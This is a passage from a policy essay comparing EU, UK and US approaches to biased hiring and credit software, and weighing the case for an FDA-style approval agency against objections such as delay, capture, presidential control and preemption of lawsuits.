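| First set of banned uses, including inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

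An exemption for older software may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. One lawful sale before that date is enough to qualify. A vendor that sold its first copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could keep selling the same version to private employers for years. Redesigning the tool to remove a bias might end the exemption, which gives the vendor a reason not to do it.

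EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups, calls the changes a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks by contrast that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus delayed the duties without fixing this. She is right that most of the duties survive. For job applicants, though, EDRi's objection is more serious, because the exemption could keep some tools outside those duties long after 2027.

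### Using sensitive data to find bias

European data-protection law forbids companies, with limited exceptions, from processing data on people's ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation. An employer that obeys this rule may be unable to tell whether its software rejects more people from one ethnic group. The rule does not cover sex or age, so employers can compare results for men and women more easily.

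The 2024 Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. It has applied since July 2026, so companies can test their tools before the high-risk rules begin. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and must meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
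- The company limits reuse, protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls and records who sees them.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities urged legislators in January 2026 to keep the strict necessity test. The final text keeps it.

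These conditions protect privacy but make outside checks harder. The ban on sharing could stop an independent auditor from repeating the company's test, and once the data is deleted, a claimant's expert could not repeat it either. Article 4a also creates no duty for deployers to look for bias, so an employer that prefers not to know can choose not to collect the data.

### What equality bodies can do

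Every EU country has at least one equality body, a public institution that advises victims of discrimination and promotes equal treatment. Article 77 of the AI Act lets these bodies obtain the files that companies must keep. Under the 2024 version, an equality body could request the documents directly from the company and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, it has to request them from that authority, which must get them from the company if necessary and reply without undue delay. The equality body can still go straight to the company if another law gives it that power.

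If the documents do not show whether a company broke the law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system, and the authority must involve the equality body closely. This could be the most useful power in the Act for a rejected applicant, because a public institution could have the software tested without a lawsuit. However, the equality body depends on an authority that has many other products to inspect. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) asks for changes that would help equality bodies obtain the documents promptly and understand them. It also complains that the Omnibus was going ahead without adequate impact assessment.

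Two EU directives from 2024 strengthen equality bodies more generally. Governments must give them enough staff, money and technical resources and let them open inquiries on their own initiative. The bodies must be able to submit observations to courts and to bring or join cases in at least one of several ways. Each country decides whether an equality body's conclusions on a case are binding.

Two earlier cases show why that choice matters. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal, acting on a case from the country's equality ombudsman, ordered the lender Svea Ekonomi to stop scoring applicants by sex, language, age and address, under threat of a €100,000 fine. The lender had refused a man credit without looking at his own finances. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by sex, because it showed receptionist jobs mostly to women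 and mechanic jobs mostly to men. The Dutch finding was not legally binding on Meta.

Governments have been slow to set up enforcement of the AI Act. They had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it. Italy issued its decree naming them only in October 2026, according to Buza and Taha (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, and the Commission was still consulting on enforcement procedure that month. Progress on the equality-body directives, which had a deadline of 19 June 2026, is harder to judge because governments do not have to send the Commission their first full reports until 2031.

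### Germany leaves algorithms out

Germany's General Equal Treatment Act dates from 2006, and the current plan to reform it does not address algorithms. Lorch and Streitbörger trace the lockout of the Black delivery driver described earlier to training data that under-represent marginalised groups, so face recognition fails more often on them. They see the reform as a missed chance to deal with such cases.

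Supporters of the draft could answer that the existing statute forbids unjustified disadvantage at work whether a manager or a program causes it. They would be right, but a claimant must produce evidence that points to discrimination before the burden of proof moves to the employer. In *Meister* (2012), a German case, the European Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else or on what criteria, although a complete refusal to give information could count as evidence against the employer. A claimant also normally has only two months to demand compensation.

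In a 2023 legal opinion for Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, the law professors Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Emanuel Towfigh recommended giving people affected by automated decisions better access to information and giving the agency a right to sue. Those changes would directly address the shortage of evidence.

The AI Act would not clearly help the driver either. Its biometric category excludes software that only confirms a person is who he claims to be, as a courier's selfie check does. The check might still count as high-risk software for managing workers if the company used its result to end contracts. Even then, authorities could fine the company under the Act, but the driver would get no compensation from it.

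### Britain's existing law and regulators

In a very similar British case, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to his account in 2021 after the app's face check repeatedly failed to match his selfies. He brought a claim under the Equality Act, with funding from his union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality body. Uber said that people reviewed such decisions. It failed to have the claim thrown out and settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Because the case never reached a full hearing, no tribunal decided whether the software was biased.

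The Equality Act also requires British public bodies to consider, before anyone suffers harm, how their policies may affect people with different protected characteristics. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using live face recognition without first checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The court held that the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data did not excuse the police. The ruling did not require proof that the software was biased. The National Physical Laboratory later tested it and found no statistically significant racial difference in false matches at the threshold the police used. Private employers have no equivalent duty.

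In November 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, published the results of voluntary audits of companies that make hiring tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. The audits found problems that individual applicants could not have seen, but they depended on the companies' cooperation.

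British law also leaves gaps between regulators. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes argues that a set of regulators who know their fields but not AI can "look like no competent regulator at all". The ICO's audits suggest this is too harsh, though the EHRC, whose budget has been about £17 million a year, could not inspect many systems.

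### The 2026 proposal for a British regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, wants to replace much of this arrangement. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, followed a year-long inquiry with ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee heard of software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and of software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It concluded that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their products, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent a fault.

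UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary, adds that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. It also warns that putting a person somewhere in the process does not amount to meaningful human involvement, and the hospital study supports this.

The committee wants an AI Bill with these main parts:

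- bans on some uses, including inferring emotions, subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling, with the details subject to public consultation
- approval before anyone supplies or uses a system that poses a high risk to human rights
- a duty on every company in the supply chain to check for and prevent unacceptable risks, according to its role
- an independent regulator that would set codes of practice, monitor harm, take complaints and punish breaches

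*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator could take systems off the market and that the committee saw the EU's Act as a useful starting point for companies' duties. The British plan goes further on approval than the EU, which lets most developers approve their own systems. It is the closest that any official body in Europe has come to proposing an FDA-style agency for biased software. But it leaves the details to later codes, including what evidence of fairness a company would need.

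The same bill would also prohibit very powerful AI systems that could cause widespread harm or escape human control. That would give one regulator the two jobs that American proposals usually separate.

Some witnesses also wanted changes to equality claims. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) recommends requiring bias assessments for high-risk systems and reversing the burden of proof for victims. Claimants would then no longer have to begin by proving facts that suggest discrimination, which is the step where an applicant who cannot see the software is most likely to fail.

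The government owed the committee a reply by 14 November. It had not published one by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and academics urge the Prime Minister to act. In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told a different committee that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond and keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The law on the most powerful AI models that ministers promised in 2024 would not have covered ordinary hiring or credit software.

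British governments have long argued that existing regulators should deal with most AI where people use it, because they understand the setting, and that new rules could slow economic growth. The regulators' evidence partly supports this. Officials from the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator, appeared before the committee in February 2026. Computer Weekly reported that they needed money and closer cooperation, and that they warned legal powers alone would not be enough. The EU also had to postpone its rules because the standards and authorities were not ready, which favours caution. These arguments do not answer the committee's point about developers. More money would let the EHRC support more couriers like Manjang, but it would not require a vendor to test a product before selling it.

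### Where each system has gaps

The EU's equality directives and national laws cover much of the same ground as the British Equality Act. In practice, the two systems differ because the EU also has the AI Act's product rules and the UK has no equivalent.

| Situation | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | British law now |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor trains a hiring tool on a poor measure of good work | The vendor must record what its data measure, and an authority can inspect the record | Usually nobody outside the company looks until someone complains |
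| A person writes a rule that rejects older applicants | Probably outside the Act | Age discrimination, unless the employer can justify it |
| A private landlord uses biased tenant-screening software | Outside the Act, unless the software scores credit | The tenant can sue over most protected characteristics, but not age |
| A rejected applicant wants compensation | None under the Act, so she must use national equality law | A tribunal can award it, without an upper limit |
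| A public body buys software without asking about bias | It must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system | It breaks its equality duty, as in *Bridges* |

The EU's rules also reach companies outside its borders. A British firm that sells a new hiring tool to employers in the EU after the rules take effect will have to prepare the full technical file. If a British applicant brings a claim over the same tool, a tribunal could order the firm to hand over that file.

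## What are the main objections to an approval agency, and how strong are they?

Vendors can sell hiring software in the US, EU and UK without first getting a regulator's permission. Much of the evidence for and against requiring approval comes from agencies that already approve drugs, medical devices, aircraft and pesticides.

### Delay and cost

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue against licensing AI in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), an essay for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. They say companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an official approval would often be obsolete before it arrived. The FDA's lighter 510(k) route takes 139 days on average, and a vendor that updates weekly would release about 20 new versions in that time.

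Thierer and Chilson do not estimate the harm from delay, but economists have tried to measure it for drugs. In 1973 Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had more than halved after Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Later researchers found a smaller fall in Britain, where the rules were looser, so regulation probably explains only part of the American drop.

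British doctors could prescribe practolol, a beta blocker, from 1970, and the pharmacologist William Wardell calculated that it could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA did not approve a beta blocker for preventing second heart attacks until 1981. But practolol also damaged patients' eyes and caused an abdominal disease that killed some of them, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

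Approval has also kept ineffective products away from patients. After 1962 the FDA re-examined drugs it had approved on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Faster review can still be worthwhile. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster drug approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew.

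Delaying hiring software doesn't kill people, as delaying a drug can, but it could hurt applicants if the software is fairer than the recruiters it would replace. *Hiring as Exploration* (Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, 2020) compared two models with recruiters, using a large company's records. A model that deliberately gave chances to unfamiliar kinds of applicant chose a better and more diverse group of candidates than the recruiters had. A conventional model also chose better candidates, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. An agency that delayed both models would have held back the fair one along with the biased one.

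A simple calculation shows what the trade-off depends on. Suppose a tool stays in use for five years and review takes six months. Each year a fair tool does applicants one unit of good, compared with human recruiters, and a biased tool does one unit of harm. Review catches half the biased tools. If a share p of all tools is biased, then for the average tool:

Harm prevented = p × 0.5 × 5 = 2.5p

Good delayed = (1 − p) × 0.5

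The review is worthwhile if more than about 17% of tools are biased. If it also wrongly rejects a fifth of the fair tools, the failure rate in the sample-size example for Tutt's standard, the good lost becomes (1 − p) × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5), or 1.4 × (1 − p). The break-even share of biased tools then rises to 36%.

On these assumptions, wrong rejections do more harm than the delay that Thierer and Chilson emphasise. An agency could limit wrong rejections by letting vendors collect more data and reapply. The calculation cannot settle the argument, because nobody knows what share of hiring tools is biased. About 11% of positions in the pymetrics data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, while people in New York's auditing business say that many tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule.

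Writing the standard might take longer than reviewing any one product. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) gives the example of the federal limit on fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change that one number, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation. A standard that set a maximum gap between racial groups would be at least as contentious.

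### Does approval suit discrimination?

Thierer and Chilson also argue that a single AI regulator would have no distinct expertise. Judging the risks of AI in policing takes different knowledge from judging them in music or gaming, and dozens of agencies already know their own industries. Thierer and Chilson would expand those agencies' powers where a serious risk remained.

This is a strong argument against a regulator for all AI. It is weaker against one that handles only discrimination, because the technical work in hiring, lending and housing is much the same: comparing selection rates, questioning what the model is built to predict and searching for a fairer model. The existing agencies also haven't done what the essay expected. It cited new EEOC guidance on AI as a sign that the government was already acting, but the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025, and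 federal agencies have since stopped looking for unintentional bias.

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a leading history of the FDA, looks more closely at whether approval suits AI. They define approval regulation as requiring a company to carry out a minimum of experiments and basing the government's licence, at least partly, on the results. They think a simple version would suit the most powerful AI models badly, and they identify four difficulties. They were not writing about discrimination, but one can ask whether hiring software raises the same difficulties.

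| Difficulty | Drugs | Most powerful AI models | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the product | A chemical at a stated dose | One model with countless uses | One purpose, but many client versions and movable cut-offs |
| Deep uncertainty about the harm | Trials can measure illness and death | Nobody can list all the harms or their odds | A known harm, measurable in selection rates, though people disagree about what is fair |
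| Harm that spreads to others | Rare, with antibiotic resistance an exception | Possible, for instance after theft of a model | Limited, though employers that share a model may reject the same people |
| Work divided among many firms | Mostly one maker, with doctors choosing who takes the drug | Developers, cloud companies and firms that build on the model | Model developer, vendor, employer and recruiter all affect the result |

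Approval is better suited to discrimination than to the dangers of powerful models, mainly because examiners know what to look for. The hardest problem is dividing the work, since an employer can make an acceptable tool unacceptable by raising the cut-off score.

The FDA dealt with a similar problem with dangerous drugs by regulating how people use them. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. The maker could supply the drug only through registered doctors and pharmacies, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. An agency could likewise license a hiring tool only for employers that agree to report their selection rates and keep to a tested range of cut-offs. That would require far more supervision than checking the vendor's file, because one vendor may have hundreds of clients.

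Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which recommends approval for the most powerful models, sets out other measures for governments to pursue first.

### Capture and box-ticking

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Thierer and Chilson think single-industry regulators are most at risk, partly because established firms can help write rules that burden their rivals. They found it telling that senators gave OpenAI's Sam Altman such a friendly reception in 2023 when he asked for a licensing agency.

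Critics can find some evidence at the FDA that an approval agency may grow too close to the industry it regulates. Company fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's human drug programme, and the agency negotiates both the fees and its review deadlines with industry. Carpenter and several colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found that 15 of 26 doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs before leaving the agency had gone on to work or consult for drug companies. The prospect of such a job gives reviewers a reason to stay on good terms with applicants, but companies may hire them for their expertise, so these moves do not prove that anyone approved a bad drug.

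The AI Now Institute warns of "check-box certification", in which a company completes the paperwork without making its product safer. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that auditors' honesty can depend heavily on who pays them. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) found that auditors reported about 7% of plants over the legal limit for particles when about 59% were. The researchers then randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck their readings. Those auditors reported far more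 honestly, and the plants cut their pollution. New York City's hiring law lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An approval agency could instead assign auditors, pay them centrally and recheck their work.

The worry about small firms is harder to answer. In the earlier example, a company needed about 42,500 applicants to show that its tool met Tutt's standard. A vendor with 4 million past applications already has that evidence, but a start-up has none, so the rule would protect the largest vendors unless start-ups had a way to gather data. A regulator of hiring tools could allow small, supervised trials, just as Congress lets companies try unapproved medical devices on limited numbers of patients.

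Tutt replies that dividing power among several authorities may not prevent capture. He quotes Bar-Gill and Warren, who argued that consumer groups struggle to match the banks' lobbying in many state legislatures at once and might do better at a single federal regulator. That is plausible for writing rules, but having several authorities enforce them offers some protection against capture. If each of three had a 30% chance of capture, independently of the others, the chance that all three would be captured is only 2.7%. But federal agencies are not independent of each other. In April 2025, one executive order directed all of them to give disparate impact low priority.

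### A regulator that answers to the president

Tutt listed political independence among the requirements for regulating algorithms. Congress has traditionally tried to provide it by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

The Court overruled what was left of that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Six justices held that the Constitution gives the president all executive power, so he must be free to dismiss those who exercise it. Making binding rules, judging cases within an agency and suing companies in the government's name all count as executive power,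 and a commission that licensed algorithms would surely exercise it too.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of commissions at will. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld its governors' protection against removal without cause, citing the bank's distinct history. The vote was 5–4, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A regulator of hiring software would have no comparable history.

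*Slaughter* rules out an independent commission of the kind Tutt hoped for, but not an agency like the FDA, whose commissioner the president has always been free to dismiss. The FDA's independence rests mostly on custom and on its permanent scientific staff, and politicians have sometimes overridden both. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, stopped the FDA from letting girls under 17 buy emergency contraception without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the agency to lift the age limit. Permanent staff also have less job security than before. Caputo notes that a 2026 rule lets the government reclassify some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will.

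Courts provide a better check on unfair refusals than on careless approvals, because a company that cannot sell its product has an obvious reason to sue, while people who object to an approval often have no right to sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a challenge to the FDA's decisions on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it had suffered no injury of their own. A rejected job applicant would have a stronger case, but she would have to show that the approval caused her rejection.

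Congress could still make an agency harder for one president to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If seats were divided between the parties, at least one member of the minority would then have to agree to each decision. Either rule could also paralyse the agency. Requiring four votes out of five would protect applicants if the agency wanted to weaken a bias standard, but the same requirement for approving products could keep good software off the market for years.

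Other recent Supreme Court decisions matter less for approval than for ordinary enforcement. Caputo notes that the Court has ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of the law and, in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), moved some civil penalties from agencies to jury trials. An approval agency would therefore have less influence over how courts interpret its own statute. But it would keep its strongest power, refusing licences, because a refusal is not a fine.

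The agency would also have to judge software that the president's own departments use. Caputo cites an official inventory of 3,611 federal uses of AI, 445 of which the government labelled high-impact. A director the president can dismiss would find it awkward to reject that software.

Federal judges are the best protected from any one president because they serve for life, and Mobley's case has continued through the federal retreat. But they are slow and can act only when someone sues. States can act sooner and answer to different voters, but they face federal lawsuits and attempts by Congress to override them. Colorado gave way within weeks of the Justice Department's move against its Act. Keeping all three would make it much harder for one election to end enforcement, but it would also leave companies with several sets of rules, which Tutt hoped to avoid.

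### Would a pass mark be a quota?

A rule that a hiring tool must select Black applicants at 80% or more of the rate for white applicants would face an immediate constitutional challenge. American courts apply their strictest test when the government classifies people by race. In 2023 the Supreme Court used that test to strike down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

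The closest precedent involves another licensing agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It compared the racial make-up of each broadcaster's staff with that of the local workforce, and examined a station's licence renewal more closely if minority employees fell below half their local share. The FCC said it used the comparison only to choose which stations to examine. In *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the policy pressured stations to hire by race, and struck it down.

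A fixed pass mark would exert more pressure than the FCC's rule. In the earlier example, a tool that never made a mistake selected 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. To reach a ratio of 0.80, the vendor would have to select 100 unqualified people from group B or turn away 125 qualified people from group A. If the groups were racial, the vendor would be choosing people by race to satisfy the government.

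An agency would be on firmer ground if a low ratio only obliged the vendor to justify its tool, which is how disparate impact works now. The agency would compare applicants who took the same test, and the vendor could defend the tool by proving that its scores predict good work. The FCC had compared a station's staff with the population, which is weak evidence that any hiring practice was unfair. Even so, the current Justice Department would probably call such a rule unlawful, and *Ricci* left the constitutional question open.

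Rules about accuracy carry even less legal risk. Making an oximeter work as well on dark skin as on light skin takes nothing from anyone, whereas giving a job to one applicant denies it to another. An agency could require a tool to identify good workers equally reliably in each group, although it would need a trustworthy record of who was good. The legal risk also depends on the characteristic, because courts are less strict about classifications by sex than by race, and much less strict about age and disability. They might uphold a separate pass mark for older applicants where they would reject one for Black applicants.

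### Approval as a shield

An agency's approval could also protect a company from state-law suits by people its product harms, because the Constitution makes federal law override conflicting state law (preemption). Four Supreme Court cases show when approval can have this effect: *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) and *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026).

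| Case | The injury | What the agency had done | Could the victim sue under state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* | Part of a pacemaker failed, and the patient needed emergency surgery | FDA cleared the part through 510(k) | Yes |
| *Riegel* | A balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery | FDA gave it full premarket approval | Mostly no |
| *Levine* | A musician lost her forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug | FDA approved the drug and its label | Yes |
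| *Durnell* | A man blamed his cancer on 20 years of using the weedkiller Roundup | EPA approved a label without a cancer warning | Not for failure to warn |

The two device cases were decided under a clause in the 1976 law on medical devices that forbids states to impose any requirement "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for the device. The Court treats a state's ordinary duty not to sell dangerous products as a requirement, so the clause can bar a lawsuit based on that duty.

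The outcome then depends on whether the FDA itself has required anything specific. In *Lohr* it had not. It had cleared the device under the 510(k) process because the device resembled an older one, and it had told Medtronic not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of safety. Staff spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 on a full approval. In *Riegel* the FDA had examined the catheter itself, and Medtronic could not change the design in any way that affected safety without permission. A jury that found the design unsafe would in effect have required a different one. The Court still allowed state claims that only enforce the federal requirements.

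Congress wrote no such clause for prescription drugs. Wyeth argued that it could not have changed its label without breaking federal law, but FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning before getting approval. At least 20 people had suffered similar amputations since the 1960s. The Court held that the company was responsible for its label at all times and upheld the jury's award.

*Durnell*, decided four days before *Slaughter*, returned to the reasoning of *Riegel*. The federal pesticide law has a clause much like the one for devices, and a manufacturer must use the label the EPA has approved. The Court held, seven to two, that Missouri could not make Monsanto liable for leaving out a cancer warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that an approval records the agency's judgement, which a court should be able to find wrong.

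Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Durnell* applies. Michael Herz, a law professor, writes in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) that the decision depends on one provision of one statute. The law firm Dechert reads it as covering other products whose statutes have similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. Under both readings, the statute's wording is decisive, so an algorithm agency's effect on lawsuits would depend heavily on what Congress wrote.

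Suppose Congress created the agency and copied the preemption clause for medical devices. A woman rejected by an approved hiring tool sues the vendor under Illinois law, which covers discriminatory effects. The vendor replies that Illinois law would require a different tool from the one the agency approved. The vendor would have a strong argument under *Riegel*, and the state laws that now make up for the federal retreat could lose much of their force against approved software.

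Her Title VII claim would be safer, because preemption concerns only state law. Courts rarely conclude that one federal statute has implicitly overridden another. In 2014 the Supreme Court let a juice company sue Coca-Cola for misleading labelling even though FDA rules covered the label. But it has made exceptions, as in 2007, when it held that securities regulation blocked an antitrust suit against investment banks because the suit would have conflicted with that regulation.

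Approval could weaken a Title VII claim even without blocking it. A judge might accept the agency's decision as good evidence that the tool is job-related. The last step of the case would be even harder for the plaintiff, who must name a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. If vendors could not alter an approved model without permission, the employer could argue that it had not refused the alternative because the law forbade the change.

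Congress could prevent most of this with a few provisions:

1. Approval is no defence to a discrimination claim under federal or state law, and does not prove that a tool is job-related.
2. The agency's standards are a minimum, and states may require more.
3. A vendor may release a change that reduces a disparity at once and report it afterwards, as drug companies may with stronger warnings.
4. People who sue can obtain the evidence that the vendor gave the agency.

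If Congress wanted companies to remain liable for approved algorithms, the statute would have to say so explicitly and also rule out implied conflicts between lawsuits and the agency's rules. The federal car safety law says that meeting its standards does not exempt a company from liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a car without an airbag, because the suit conflicted with the government's deliberate decision to give manufacturers a choice of safety devices.

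Getting such a statute through Congress would be difficult. As Tutt recognised, companies might support a federal agency partly to gain protection from lawsuits, and they would lobby for that protection. It would be worth a great deal to them. Monsanto, for example, has paid about $11 billion to settle more than 100,000 Roundup claims, according to Herz. Congress seldom takes such protection away once companies have it. Bills to reverse *Riegel* never passed, and Herz doesn't expect the bill against *Durnell* to pass either. The risk of such protection is therefore a serious objection to any bill that leaves open whether companies can still be sued, but not to one that settles this clearly at the start.

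### The rejected applicant's claim

Many civil-rights lawyers would object to approval even if it blocked no lawsuits. In their view, discrimination wrongs a particular person, who is entitled to an answer and a remedy. A product regulator instead decides how much fault is tolerable across a whole population. The FDA weighs benefits against risks, and the Supreme Court noted in *Riegel* that the agency had allowed a heart device for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. That was a reasonable decision about very sick children, but equality law does not usually excuse a wrong to one person because it benefits others.

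Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 200 men and 80 women. The women's pass rate is exactly 0.80 of the men's, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. At the men's rate, 100 women would have passed, 20 more than actually did. A regulator that set its threshold at 0.80 could accept the tool. Under Title VII the women could still sue, though they would need to show that a gap that size was unlikely to be due to chance.

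Taking away job applicants' right to sue would cost them less money than it might seem. Title VII allows damages for distress, and punitive damages, only for intentional discrimination. Someone who proves disparate impact can get back pay, a job or a court order. None of the 15 algorithm cases that Chien and colleagues found had ended in a final judgment of discrimination. Most applicants will never know they have a claim, so an agency that stopped a biased tool would do them more good than the right to sue. The objection is therefore persuasive against replacing lawsuits with agency approval, but much less so against having both.

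Congress has sometimes replaced lawsuits with a fund. Since 1988, a federal programme financed by a tax on each dose has paid about $5 billion to people injured by common childhood vaccines, and manufacturers have been largely protected from lawsuits. A similar fund would pay rejected job applicants faster than a lawsuit like Mobley's, but nobody would rule on whether the vendor or the employer had done anything wrong.

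Such a fund would also have trouble deciding whom to pay. In the example, 420 women were rejected and about 20 of them would have passed a fair test, but the statistics cannot show which ones. Judges have the same problem in group lawsuits, and sometimes divide the back pay among everyone who might have been entitled to it.
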